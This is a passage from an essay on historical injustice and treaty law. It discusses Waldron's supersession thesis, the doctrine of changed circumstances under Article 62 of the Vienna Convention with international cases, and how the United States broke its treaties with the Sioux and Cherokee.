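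Waldron answered in 2022 that distrust and continuing injustice may well prevent a state from functioning properly, and that this bears on whether supersession has occurred. He does not think it counts against the thesis, which is only that supersession can occur. He is right as a point of logic, but the concession weakens his argument against returning authority to Indigenous nations, which relies on the modern state doing necessary jobs that those nations could not do. Where the state does those jobs badly for Indigenous people, that argument gives them little reason to accept the state's rule.

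Theorists of structural injustice, such as Catherine Lu and Alasia Nuti, focus on reforming the institutions that disadvantage people today, whoever set them up, rather than on reviving old claims. Lambrecht supports such reforms but worries that, if they were the only remedy, they could push aside redress for particular past wrongs, much as Waldron's thesis does. Nuti accepts that redress for wrongs that are truly over should sometimes give way to present justice.

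### Whose standards decide

Waldron's thesis needs a theory of justice to determine which changes count. Christie, an Inuvialuit legal scholar, objects that this leaves Indigenous law and morality little or no role in the matter. He examines how supersession arguments work in British Columbia and concludes that people should not use them in Canada at all. Meyer and Waligore think his reasoning applies wherever the parties don't share an understanding of what makes a change relevant.

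The choice of standard can easily decide the outcome. Harrison notes that for many Indigenous groups, particular lands are part of the group's identity. The group might therefore cease to exist when it loses them, even if every member survives and prospers. On that view, the grandchildren's good jobs in town are little evidence that the claim has faded. Waldron conceded in 2022 that his account of people's ties to land was thin, and that Indigenous understandings should complement it.

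Adding another view of land to the theory would not settle who does the weighing. Canada's Supreme Court allows governments to infringe Aboriginal title when they can justify it, which looks like partial supersession. But the court that assesses the justification belongs to the state that wants to infringe the title.

The political theorist Burke Hendrix accepts the thesis in the abstract but objects to applying it selectively. English-speaking settler societies generally respect old titles without asking whether circumstances have changed. An heir to a large estate does not normally have to show that he needs it or that nobody else needs it more. As long as these societies protect property in this way, Hendrix thinks, Indigenous peoples may appeal to the same principles, even if they would ideally prefer different ones. Waldron acknowledged that the courts and politics often leave them little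 choice. Hendrix's argument would no longer hold in a society that applied supersession to everyone's property, but no settler society has come close to doing that.

Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks the thesis is stronger than Waldron made it. Over generations, citizens form expectations about land, and state institutions confirm them. Loewe argues that these legitimate expectations make moral demands of their own, which anyone deciding whether to return territory must consider. He sees compensation as a response to the present consequences of past injustice, so it would not be a sum that has accumulated since 1860.

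This helps explain why it would be wrong to evict a family that bought its farm in good faith. But a state partly chooses which expectations to protect. New Zealand's settlers expected to keep the land they had bought from the Crown, and Māori expected the Crown to honour the assurances it had given them at Waitangi. If expectations matter because a state has formally endorsed them, those that rest on a treaty should matter a great deal.

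## When may a treaty be set aside because the world has changed?

States sign treaties because they expect circumstances to change and want some of each other's conduct to stay the same anyway. A few scholars think the rule that agreements must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*) leaves no room for pleading changed circumstances. Waldron's 2005 lecture quotes one of them as remarking that if circumstances never changed, states would hardly need binding treaties.

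Some changes leave a treaty without a purpose. Lord McNair, a British authority on treaty law, gave the example of a harbour that silts up after two states have made a treaty about it. Neither state gains from insisting that ships still call there. The doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "while things stand thus", can release a party from a treaty after a change that fundamental.

The International Law Commission had a more practical reason for keeping the doctrine. It observed in 1966 that if the law offered no way out of an unduly burdensome treaty, the parties would probably act outside the law. A lawful exit therefore helps protect the general rule that treaties must be kept. That rule must also limit the doctrine, because a government that wants to leave a treaty can always find something that has changed since it signed.

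Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the doctrine is an unwritten term of every treaty or a separate rule of law. If it is an unwritten term, the main task is to work out what the parties took for granted when they signed. If it is a separate rule, the law can impose limits that the parties never thought of. The modern version combines elements of both views. In his lecture, Waldron asked whether the doctrine might apply to the Treaty of Waitangi. Bennett and Roughan reject that idea in *Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Treaty of Waitangi*.

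### The Black Sea, 1870–71

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea. On 31 October 1870 the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, issued a circular announcing that Russia would no longer observe the ban. Russia complained that a new Romanian state had emerged since 1856 and that other naval powers had entered the sea. Baron Brunnow, a Russian minister, remarked that "in our time, treaties rarely live to a great age." The timing suited Russia, because France, one of the victors of 1856, was losing a war with Prussia.

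The philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to calm calls for war in Britain. He condemned the way Russia had acted, which he thought likely to destroy faith in treaties generally. But he also argued that nations have no right to bind themselves further ahead than people can foresee, since changed circumstances may make it wrong or unwise to keep their promises. "No treaty is fit to be perpetual," he wrote to an acquaintance. He wanted nations to make treaties only for limited periods.

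The London weekly *The Spectator* answered Mill on 26 November in *The Peacemongers*. The article accepted that treaties cannot last forever, but insisted that asking for release from an agreement is quite different from tearing it up because it is inconvenient. Russia had claimed a right to annul any treaty at its own discretion, and any other country could copy it. Mill had argued that when someone breaks a promise to you, you are not obliged to shed their blood over it. The magazine replied that Britain had made its own promise to Turkey in 1856, and that letting Russia go unopposed would break it.

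The powers then met in London. According to Project Runeberg's *Arbitration*, their representatives signed a protocol on 17 January 1871 declaring that no power can free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. Russia signed too, and the conference then gave it more or less what it had wanted. Waldron finds the declaration unconvincing, understandably, because the other powers were consenting to a change Russia had already announced, which they were not prepared to fight over. They did at least establish that Russia needed their consent, which Gorchakov's circular had denied.

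### Article 62, condition by condition

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention put the doctrine into written law. Under the official text, published by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), a party may not invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end or leave a treaty unless several conditions are met. To see how they work, suppose that the island with the fishing village and the mainland are separate states, and that the mainland promised the free ferry in a treaty. A toll-free bridge has now opened, and the mainland wants to stop the boat.

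The plea can succeed only if the parties did not foresee the change. If engineers were already drawing up plans for the bridge when the two governments signed, the mainland's plea would probably fail.

The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The island's lack of any other link to the mainland would probably qualify, because nobody would have asked for a ferry if another link had existed. The fact that the mainland had a socialist government at the time would not qualify, even if that government favored ferries.

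The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)*, a 1973 judgment, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held that the change must add to the burden of the duty until performing it becomes something essentially different from what the party took on. The bridge doesn't add to the burden, because the mainland has to run the same boat on the same route at much the same cost, only with hardly anyone on board. On the court's reading, a duty that has become pointless but no more burdensome would survive.

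Even a party that meets all these conditions can't use the plea against a treaty that establishes a boundary. Otherwise any shift in population or power might reopen a border.

Under the last restriction, the clean-hands rule, a party may not rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation it owed to another party. If the mainland had breached the treaty by cutting the ferry to one sailing a month, and most of the islanders had moved away as a result, the mainland couldn't then argue that the island had too few people to justify a ferry.

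This rule is in tension with Waldron's view that the raiders in his waterhole story may go on drinking even when their own invasion made them depend on the water. Under Article 62, a state in the raiders' position couldn't cite the results of its own invasion as a reason for leaving a treaty with its victims. Waldron could reply that he is concerned with thirsty individuals, while Article 62 applies to states. That difference is real, but it also means that the state has less excuse than its citizens who took no part in the raid.

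The convention also requires a party that wants to leave to notify the others in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either side may start conciliation. The convention itself gives neither side a right to go to court in a dispute about Article 62, so two states can disagree for decades about whether a treaty has lapsed without a ruling.

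### Iceland and the cod

The *Fisheries Jurisdiction* dispute went to court only because Iceland and Britain had agreed in advance that it could. They made the agreement in an exchange of notes in 1961 (International Court of Justice, 1973). Britain stopped objecting to a 12-mile zone around Iceland in which only Icelanders could fish, and agreed to withdraw its boats from the zone over three years. Iceland, which intended to claim more of the sea later, promised to give Britain six months' notice if it did so and to let either side take any dispute about the extension to the court.

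In 1971 Iceland announced that it would extend its limit, and later settled on 50 miles. Britain went to the court in April 1972. Iceland refused to take part and told the court by letter that the agreement had ended.

Part of Iceland's argument was that it had made a concession for something it could now have without one. In 1961 it had accepted the court's authority to get Britain to recognise a 12-mile limit, but ten years later many states, including Britain, claimed 12 miles. Iceland's prime minister said his country would probably not have made the agreement if it had known how things would go. The court accepted that changes in the law can sometimes justify a plea of changed circumstances. But the agreement had also been meant to provide a way of settling later claims, and that purpose still applied.

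Iceland also argued that modern fleets could catch far more fish and that its people depended on fishing to live. Britain replied that each trawler had become more efficient but there were fewer of them, and that the total catch had changed little since 1960. The court didn't settle the point. It held that even if Iceland was right, the danger to its fish might justify a wider limit but could not change Iceland's 1961 duty to let judges decide whether it did. By fourteen votes to one, the court found that it could hear the case.

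This makes the judgment a fairly weak test of the doctrine, because better fishing boats hardly make a duty to appear in court more burdensome. The court's other reason applies more widely. Britain had already done its part by accepting the 12-mile zone and withdrawing its boats, and Iceland had enjoyed the benefits for a decade. The court called it "particularly inadmissible" for a party that had received such benefits to cancel the duties it had accepted in return. This principle, which Article 62 does not state explicitly, would matter a great deal for any treaty in which one side hands over land at the start and the other promises schools, payments or protection for the future.

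Britain's court victory did little to help its trawlers. Iceland enforced its 50-mile limit and extended it to 200 miles in 1975, and Britain accepted the new limit the following year after several confrontations at sea.

### The Danube dams

Hungary made a broader plea in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). (Waldron's lecture attributes the plea to Slovakia, the other party.) In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, had signed a treaty to build and run a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with a large power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. The project drew intense criticism in Hungary, and in 1989 the government suspended and then abandoned the work at Nagymaros. Negotiations failed, and on 19 May 1992 Hungary sent notice that the treaty would end six days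 later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water for its own use.

The Vienna Convention didn't apply directly, because both countries ratified it only after signing the treaty. The court used Article 62 anyway because it largely reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Hungary argued that several changes, including the end of communism and of the economic system of 1977, were fundamental when taken together. The court replied that the treaty was about electricity, flood control and navigation, and that the politics of the time were not connected closely enough to these aims to have been an essential basis of consent. It accepted that the project might have become less profitable, as Hungary argued, but not by enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. The court also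 did not consider advances in environmental knowledge and law completely unforeseen. Three articles of the treaty, on protecting water quality, nature and fishing, allowed the parties to adopt new standards as they emerged.

A clause that allows for adjustment makes a treaty more likely to survive a change. But it also makes it harder to argue later that nobody saw the change coming, so a badly drafted treaty with no such clause might be easier to escape.

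The court also rejected Hungary's other arguments. Hungary claimed that an ecological emergency justified its conduct, but the court answered that an emergency could at most leave the treaty "dormant" until it passed, much like a right under Meyer and Waligore's dormant supersession. Hungary also claimed that joint operation had become impossible. The court said that if so, the original reason was that Hungary hadn't done most of its share of the building, and Article 61, the convention's rule on impossibility, has a clean-hands restriction like the one in Article 62. Finally, Hungary cited Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river, which began five months after Hungary sent its notice. The court said that even if the diversion had come first, Hungary's own earlier breach had damaged its right to end the treaty on that ground.

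Both states had broken the treaty by then, and Hungary argued that an agreement both sides had repudiated could not survive. The court refused to accept this for a treaty on which the parties had spent years and a great deal of money, because doing so would undermine *pacta sunt servanda*. It held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Each side owed the other compensation, and Hungary and Slovakia, as Czechoslovakia's successor to the treaty, had to negotiate "in the light of the prevailing situation" how to achieve the treaty's aims. The changes since 1977 could therefore affect how the two countries carried out the treaty, but could not end it.

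### When the plea has worked

The argument's successes have come outside the courtroom. From 1535 onwards, the Ottoman Empire granted European powers privileges known as capitulations. Foreigners living there were largely exempt from the local courts, and their own countries' authorities judged disputes among them. From 1675, Britain could also buy two cargoes of figs and raisins in good years for the king's table, at a 3 per cent duty. In 1914 the Ottoman government announced that it was ending the capitulations, calling them obsolete and a threat to its existence. It said that no treaty could fix such matters for eternity. Some of the powers objected that it could not cancel a treaty on its own.

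After the First World War, the Allies tried to preserve the privileges in the Treaty of Sèvres. At Lausanne in 1922–23 Turkey raised the argument again, adding that it had reformed its courts and that modern states did not share jurisdiction over their own territory in this way. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States conceded that the system was out of date, and the Treaty of Lausanne provided for its end. Waldron finds this case especially interesting because the change was mainly in ideas about what a state is. But between Sèvres and Lausanne, Turkey had also won a war against Greece and forced the Allies to renegotiate, which may partly explain why an argument they had rejected in 1914 seemed stronger in 1923.

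East Germany had an easier case for leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. In September 1990 it formally notified its allies, citing the Vienna Convention's provisions on fundamental change. It was due to unite within weeks with West Germany, one of the countries the alliance existed to oppose. The political conditions that the court later found irrelevant to a dam were the whole basis of this treaty. Nobody challenged the notice. The case is unusually clear, but that limits what other states can learn from it, because few states leave a treaty just before they cease to exist.

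In both cases the other parties eventually gave way, as they had over the Black Sea. In an older case, Elizabeth I of England promised the Dutch money in 1585 for their war against Spain. When the war proved longer and more expensive than she had expected, she told them that agreements hold only while things remain the same. The Dutch released her because they were afraid of angering her. A plea of changed circumstances may be a good argument that the other side accepts, or an excuse the other side is too weak to reject, and we can't tell which it was just from the fact that the treaty ended.

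The doctrine could also help a party that is owed something, though this is rarer. The peace treaty that Japan signed in San Francisco in 1951 recognised that it should pay reparations for the war but could not then afford to pay them in full. Some lawyers have argued that Japan's later prosperity was a fundamental change, so it should no longer be able to use the treaty as a defence against claims by women whom its army had forced into sexual slavery. This argument seems reasonable if the treaty let Japan pay less because it was poor.

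### Agreeing on an exit in advance

States can avoid much of this by writing an exit into the treaty. Mill proposed a fixed term. *The Spectator* worried that fixed terms would force the powers to hold a congress every few years, risking war each time, and suggested perpetual treaties that any party could leave on a year's notice. If the Treaty of Paris had contained such a clause, Russia could have left the Black Sea arrangement lawfully, and Britain would have had to decide only whether the arrangement was worth a war. The magazine also suggested naming a weak, neutral country as arbitrator, with power to consider whether a treaty had fallen out of use or become impossible to perform.

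The magazine saw the weakness in its own proposal. If Russia could cancel the Black Sea clauses because they were inconvenient, it could cancel a clause requiring a year's notice for the same reason. But a promise to give notice is easier to keep, since a government that can leave lawfully in a year has less reason to leave unlawfully today.

Exit clauses vary in how much discretion they give a departing state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. This resembles Article 62, but the events don't have to be unforeseen, and the withdrawing state judges whether they qualify. Other treaties delay the full effect of withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, has a sunset clause that protects existing investments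 for years after a state withdraws. Some states might hope to avoid that delay by pleading changed circumstances, but *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, from the treaty's own organisation, warns that the plea is available only in exceptional cases.

An exit clause suits parties that exchange benefits year by year, because if one stops, the other can stop too. It suits the islanders much less, because they gave up the harbour on the first day. A party that performs first would do better to ask for a clause that returns what it gave if the other side leaves.

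### Promises between persons

Ordinary morality is less definite than Article 62 about changed circumstances. In book III of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that people clearly agree that a promise binds if a number of conditions hold. For example, the promiser must know how the other person understood it, it must not have been obtained by force or fraud, keeping it must not harm the person it was made to or demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser, and circumstances must not have materially changed. When one of these conditions fails, he thought, thoughtful people stop agreeing about whether the promise binds.

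English courts had to be more decisive after King Edward VII fell ill in June 1902, two days before his coronation. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use Krell's flat in Pall Mall on the two days when the royal processions would pass, though the written agreement didn't mention them. Henry could still have used the flat, but the Court of Appeal held that both men had understood the processions to be the foundation of the contract, and that he did not have to pay the £50 still due. Krell kept the £25 that Henry had paid in advance. Lawyers call this frustration of purpose, and Waldron notes that *rebus sic stantibus* borrows from the contract doctrines of frustration and impossibility.

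The same court was stricter with a man who had hired a steamboat to take passengers to the king's naval review and on a cruise around the fleet. The review was cancelled, but he still had to pay because the ships remained at anchor and were worth seeing.

*Krell v Henry* goes further than the court's 1973 reading of Article 62, because it excused Henry even though paying £50 was no harder after the king fell ill than before. Even so, it doesn't seem to help the government that wants to stop its empty ferry. Henry was excused because what he was buying had lost its value to him. The government was buying a harbour, which is as useful as ever, and only the ferry service it promised in return has lost its value. If the villagers would rather have a clinic than an empty boat, the two sides could agree to replace the ferry with one, but it's hard to see why the government should get the harbour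 for nothing.

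## How did the United States come to break its treaties with Indian nations?

A government that thinks a treaty is out of date can ask the other side to change it. The United States often did this with Indian nations, and many treaties replaced earlier ones. When a nation refused, officials sometimes found other people to sign, stopped enforcing the treaty, or had Congress override it by law. They did all three to take the Black Hills from the Sioux.

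### What the treaties exchanged

The United States ratified 367 treaties with tribes between 1778 and 1868, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. treaty count with American Indian tribes reaches 367*. Another common figure, 374, comes from an archive series that starts in 1722. DigiTreaties lists a 1778 Delaware treaty as the eighth in that series, so the first seven are colonial. According to the encyclopedia article *Indian Treaties and Congresses*, some scholars would count five to eight more, and negotiators made over 150 others that never took effect.

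Until about 1832 the treaties mostly set borders and rules of conduct, and outsiders needed a passport to cross tribal land, according to the National Archives' *American Indian Treaties*. Later treaties were more often about land, and typically a tribe gave up most of its territory and kept a smaller part, called a reservation. The government promised to protect the reservation, make yearly payments called annuities, and often supply teachers, blacksmiths and tools. The tribe already owned the reserved land. The Supreme Court explained in 1905 that a treaty was a grant of rights by the Indians, who kept whatever they had not granted.

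Annuities also gave the government power over the tribes. According to the University of Oklahoma's *The Scope of Treaties*, some treaties let officials deduct the cost of damage done by a tribe's members from the payments, and others let them withhold a year's payment from anyone who drank alcohol.

The often repeated claim that the United States broke every one of these treaties is hard to test, because a single treaty could contain a dozen promises. MPR News' *Broken promises on display at Native American treaties exhibit* (2015) gives the example of the Treaty of Canandaigua, made with the Six Nations of New York in 1794. The government still sends them cloth every year under a clause promising goods "yearly forever", but they have lost much of the land they held then. Other promises went unenforced for generations before they were revived. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that treaties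 of 1854 and 1855 entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the fish that could be caught at their traditional fishing places.

A count of broken treaties would also leave out some of the worst cases. During the Gold Rush, federal negotiators signed 18 treaties promising reservations to Native nations in California. Under pressure from the state's lawmakers, the Senate did not ratify them. Because the treaties never came into force, the United States did not technically break them, but the nations that had signed were left without protection while settlers drove them off their land and killed many of their people.

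Historians also disagree about how unequal the bargaining was. Francis Paul Prucha examined every treaty and, according to his publisher, found that the tribes always negotiated from a position of inequality and dependence. "Always" is probably too strong. *Indian Treaties Redux*, a Commonplace review of a book by the historian Colin Calloway, points out that in colonial America the Iroquois and others still had great power and pursued their own interests. Bargaining at gunpoint became more common later, though even then the tribes sometimes had the advantage.

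### The Black Hills

The Sioux, who include the Lakota, signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie in April 1868 after a war over forts on a road through their hunting grounds. The historian Doane Robinson wrote in 1904 that this was the only American war that had ended with the government conceding everything its enemy demanded. The government agreed to abandon the forts and close the road. It set aside about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux, and promised that no unauthorised person would ever be allowed to cross it or settle there. In return, the Sioux gave up the right to live permanently anywhere else and agreed to leave settlers and railway builders alone.

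The negotiators thought carefully about which promises should end and when. The National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)* reproduces the text, which has these limits:

| Promise to the Sioux | When it could end |
|---|---|
| Daily meat and flour | after four years |
| Doctor, blacksmith, carpenter and others | after ten years, in return for $10,000 a year for education |
| Teachers and schoolhouses | after twenty years at the earliest |
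| Clothing and a yearly sum per person | after thirty years |
| Hunting outside the reservation | when too few buffalo were left "to justify the chase" |
| Exclusive use of the reservation | no end date |

The hunting clause is a changed-circumstances rule within the treaty, since the right to hunt would end when the buffalo became too scarce. The negotiators put no such condition on the reservation. Instead, under Article XII, no treaty giving up land that the Sioux held in common would be valid unless at least three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

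Prospectors had suspected since the 1830s that there was gold in the Black Hills. In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about a thousand men there, officially to find a site for an army post. According to the historian Peter Cozzens in Smithsonian magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians*, the treaty allowed that but not a search for gold, and Custer had brought two prospectors at his own expense. The Sioux thought the whole expedition broke the treaty, and a chief named Fast Bear called Custer's trail "that thieves' road". The prospectors found gold. The country was in an economic depression, newspapers were covering the find excitedly, and within a year more than a thousand miners had moved in.

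The Army made some effort to keep prospectors off Sioux land. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan, who commanded in the West, ordered his officers to use force to stop prospectors from trespassing, but he also said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights to the land. Local newspapers printed his instructions. In July 1875 General George Crook evicted many miners, after suggesting that they record their claims for when the land was opened.

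The government also tried to buy the hills. In May 1875 President Ulysses S. Grant told visiting chiefs that he could not stop the miners and that the Sioux would lose their rations unless they gave the hills up. He said their right to rations had expired and they were still fed only through Washington's goodwill. That September a commission offered $6 million for the land, or $400,000 a year to rent it. Sitting Bull, who led the bands that had rejected the 1868 treaty, refused to sell any of it. Some of the reservation chiefs were willing to sell if the price would support their people for seven generations, and the Sioux leaders asked for at least $70 million. A federal body later valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877, almost three times the offer. Three-quarters of the men may well have signed at some price, but the government offered far less. The commissioners reported that the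 Sioux would not agree without some use of force.

On 3 November 1875 Grant met a few generals and officials at the White House. Six days later Sheridan told the general in charge of the Dakota region that the order barring miners would formally remain, but the Army would no longer resist them, and that this was to be kept confidential. An aide to Crook wrote in his diary that Grant had decided the northern Sioux must go to their reservation "or be whipped". Cozzens argues from these papers that the government deliberately provoked a war, reasoning that the reservation chiefs would give up the Black Hills if the Army crushed Sitting Bull's bands. The papers record both decisions. The link between them is Cozzens's inference, but the commissioners' advice about force makes it fairly safe.

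In December 1875 the government ordered the bands hunting in the unceded country to the west to report to the reservation by 31 January 1876 or be treated as hostile. The treaty gave the Sioux the right to hunt there. The bands were snowed in and answered that they would come and talk in the spring. The commissioner of Indian affairs kept that answer to himself and described the bands as defiant. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court called the reasons for the December order "not entirely clear". Cozzens argues that officials wanted the bands to miss the deadline.

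The war began in February. Sioux and Cheyenne warriors killed all of Custer's detachment at the Little Bighorn in June, but the Army had defeated them by the following spring. The Army took horses and weapons from those who surrendered, leaving them no way to feed themselves.

Congress kept paying for the Sioux's food after the four years of promised rations ended in 1872, spending more than $1 million in each of the next two years. In August 1876 it decided to pay nothing more until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A commission headed by George Manypenny, a former commissioner of Indian affairs, arrived in September with a finished agreement and showed it only to chiefs and leading men. About 10 per cent of the adult men signed it. The treaty required 75 per cent, but Congress enacted the agreement anyway on 28 February 1877.

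The act took well over 7 million acres and ended the hunting rights. The Sioux got 900,000 acres of grazing land in the north and a promise of food until they could support themselves, as long as their children went to school and those living on farmland worked. Manypenny later wrote that the war had been "the crime of the centennial year" and had begun at the White House. Congress took more land in later years, and the Lakota have now lost over 55 million of the 60 million acres they were promised in 1868.

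### The Cherokee and their delegate

The government had removed the Cherokee from the Southeast four decades earlier. In a 1791 treaty, it had solemnly guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. In 1802 it also promised Georgia that it would obtain the Indian land inside the state's borders as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. It could keep both promises only if the Cherokee were willing to sell, and by the 1820s they were not. Then prospectors found gold on Cherokee land. Georgia declared that its own laws applied there and began giving the land to its citizens by lottery.

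Georgia also required white people living among the Cherokee to get a state licence. Samuel Worcester, a missionary, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that the Cherokee were still a distinct political community, with treaties that bound the United States, and that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The ruling is still an important source of tribal sovereignty in American law, as Bennett and Roughan note, but it did little to help the Cherokee at the time. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the governor pardoned him the next year, and President Andrew Jackson went on pressing the Cherokee to leave.

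In December 1835 federal negotiators found about twenty Cherokee men who would sign a treaty at New Echota, the nation's capital in Georgia. The treaty exchanged all the Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee government had not authorized any of the signers to give up the land. John Ross, the elected principal chief, sent the Senate a protest that he said carried more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1836 by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. Most Cherokee stayed, and in 1838 soldiers rounded them up and forced them west. About 4,000 of some 16,000 people died, by the usual estimate.

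The Treaty of New Echota satisfied American law because the president signed it and the Senate ratified it. On paper, the government could say that it had not broken the guarantee of 1791 because the Cherokee had released it from that promise. But only the Cherokee nation as a whole could do that, and just twenty of its members had agreed to the treaty. The three-quarters rule in the Sioux treaty of 1868 would have prevented such a small group from agreeing for the whole nation, which may explain why the government had to ignore the rule in 1876.

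The Treaty of New Echota promised that the Cherokee's new land would never become part of any state without their consent, but Congress made it part of Oklahoma in 1907. Article 7 also entitled the Cherokee to a delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same". Neither side acted on that article for more than 180 years. In 2019 the Cherokee Nation appointed Kimberly Teehee as its delegate, and in November 2022 the House Rules Committee held a hearing on whether to seat her. That Congress ended without a vote, and the seat was still empty when the next Congress ended in January 2025.

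Some opponents object that a delegate would represent Cherokee citizens twice, because they already vote in House elections. Another Cherokee tribe, the United Keetoowah Band, also claims the right to a delegate. Lawyers disagree about whether the House can seat a delegate by itself or needs a law that the Senate and president also approve. The largest problem is probably the treaty's wording. The promise takes effect only when Congress chooses to act, so Congress can say it has not broken it. But the Cherokee left their homes under this treaty, and it seems unreasonable to read it as letting Congress withhold forever one of the few things it promised them in return. Neither argument relies on changed circumstances, and adding a seat to the House is no harder now than it was in 1836.

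### How the law made room for the breach

In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes, partly because its two chambers were quarreling over treaties that only the Senate could approve but the House had to fund. The 1871 law left existing treaties in force. Officials went on negotiating, and ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher, counts 97 "agreements" between 1870 and 1904. An agreement took effect when both chambers enacted it as an ordinary law, as they did with the one that Manypenny brought back from the Sioux.

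That left the question of whether an ordinary law could override an older treaty. The Supreme Court had already allowed this in 1871, when it let a federal tobacco tax apply in Cherokee country despite a treaty exemption. The leading case concerned the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, whose Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 had the same three-quarters rule as the Sioux treaty. In 1892 government commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. According to FindLaw's text of the case, the Indian agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 456 signatures would have been well over three-quarters. But 456 is three-quarters of 608, so the agreement would fail if the agent had missed more than 46 men. The Supreme Court later accepted that the signatures had fallen short.

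Congress passed a law based on the agreement in 1900. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop it, arguing among other things that it took the tribes' property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that Congress had always had the power to abrogate an Indian treaty, so the number of signatures made no difference. The Court presumed that Congress would use this power only when circumstances demanded it "in the interest of the country and the Indians themselves" (quoted in the University of Oklahoma's *Lonewolf v. Hitchcock*). Tribes wronged by Congress would have to seek redress from Congress itself.

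The Court's reasoning in *Lone Wolf* resembles the doctrine of changed circumstances without the conditions that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention attaches to it. The Court assumed that Congress would have a good reason and declined to check. American courts would also let Congress override a treaty with France, but France would still have a claim under international law. The tribes had no international court to hear such a claim. Until 1946 they also generally could not sue the United States over a treaty in American courts unless Congress passed a special law allowing it.

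The rule had one advantage for the tribes. Since it was up to Congress to end a treaty, judges did not need to ask whether an old one had gone out of date. A treaty that Congress has not ended remains law, however much the country has changed. Waldron thought he saw *rebus sic stantibus* applied in some American fishing cases, but Bennett and Roughan reply that the courts were interpreting the treaties' own terms.

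It is not always clear whether a statute has overridden a treaty. Wilkinson and Volkman (1975), in *Judicial Review of Indian Treaty Abrogation*, argued that judges were confused about how to tell, and that this hurt tribes. Until 1980, courts presumed that Congress had acted in good faith when it took treaty land. That year the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux and said that courts must look at what Congress had actually done, but Congress kept its power to override treaties.

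### What officials said and what moved them

Jackson told Congress in 1830 that removal would be good for the Indians, who would be free of the states and could become "civilized" at their own pace. He may have believed it, but removal also gave Georgia the Indian land it had been asking for since 1802. Georgia was making life miserable for the Cherokee in defiance of federal treaties that Jackson's government had a duty to uphold. If he had mainly wanted to protect them, he could have started by supporting the Court's ruling in *Worcester*.

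Grant's claim that the Army could not hold back the miners is more plausible. It had few soldiers for a large area, and keeping people out of the hills was much harder after 1874 than when few people wanted to go there. This is the best argument that circumstances had changed. But the government had promised to keep trespassers out, and that promise was of little use to the Sioux unless it held when people wanted to trespass. The gold was hardly unforeseen, since there had been rumours of it for forty years and an Army expedition confirmed them. If Grant's advisers had thought the treaty no longer bound them, they would have had little reason to hide the decision or to keep the old order formally in place.

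The government's public reason for the war was that the Sioux were violent. ICT's *Indian Agent Report Leads to Great Sioux War* recounts that on 9 November 1875, the date of Sheridan's confidential letter, an inspector named Erwin Watkins reported that Sitting Bull's people would "laugh at the futile efforts" to subdue them. Watkins had served under Sheridan and Crook in the Civil War and probably never saw the people he described. He did not mention the treaty. Crook had told a reporter in August that the roaming bands were quiet. After the Little Bighorn, the secretary of war assured Congress that gold had not caused the conflict, and attached 58 pages of letters that did not include Sheridan's.

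HistoryNet argues that in the later nineteenth century the tribes of the Plains and Southwest were usually the first to break their treaties. Some of their members did raid settlements, and *Broken Treaties* (St. Germain, 2009) sets out to weigh the conduct of both the Lakota and the government. But under the 1868 treaty, if Sioux raided a settlement, the Sioux were to hand over the offender, or the government could deduct the damage from their annuities. The treaty did not allow the government to take the reservation.

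The last justification was that the 1877 act served the Sioux's interests. Members of Congress were truly unhappy that the Sioux were not becoming farmers as planned, even though the government had spent nearly $13 million on them in seven years. The government later argued that it had since spent at least $43 million on rations for the Sioux, far more than the hills were worth in 1877. The courts were not persuaded. They found no sign that anyone in Congress had considered the rations a fair price for the land, and they saw the conditions attached to them as an attempt to coerce the Sioux. The Sioux needed the rations largely because the same act had taken their hunting grounds.

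The government kept the 1868 treaty at first. It left the forts that summer and closed the road, as the Sioux had insisted, though the new transcontinental railway was about to make the road less useful. Eight years later, gold had been found in the hills, and the Sioux had lost their horses and guns and depended on the government for food. Statistical studies have since looked for a link between power and treaty terms across hundreds of agreements. In this case, the same two parties dealt with each other twice within a decade, and the treaty protected the Sioux less as they grew weaker.

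## Does the balance of power predict which promises are kept?

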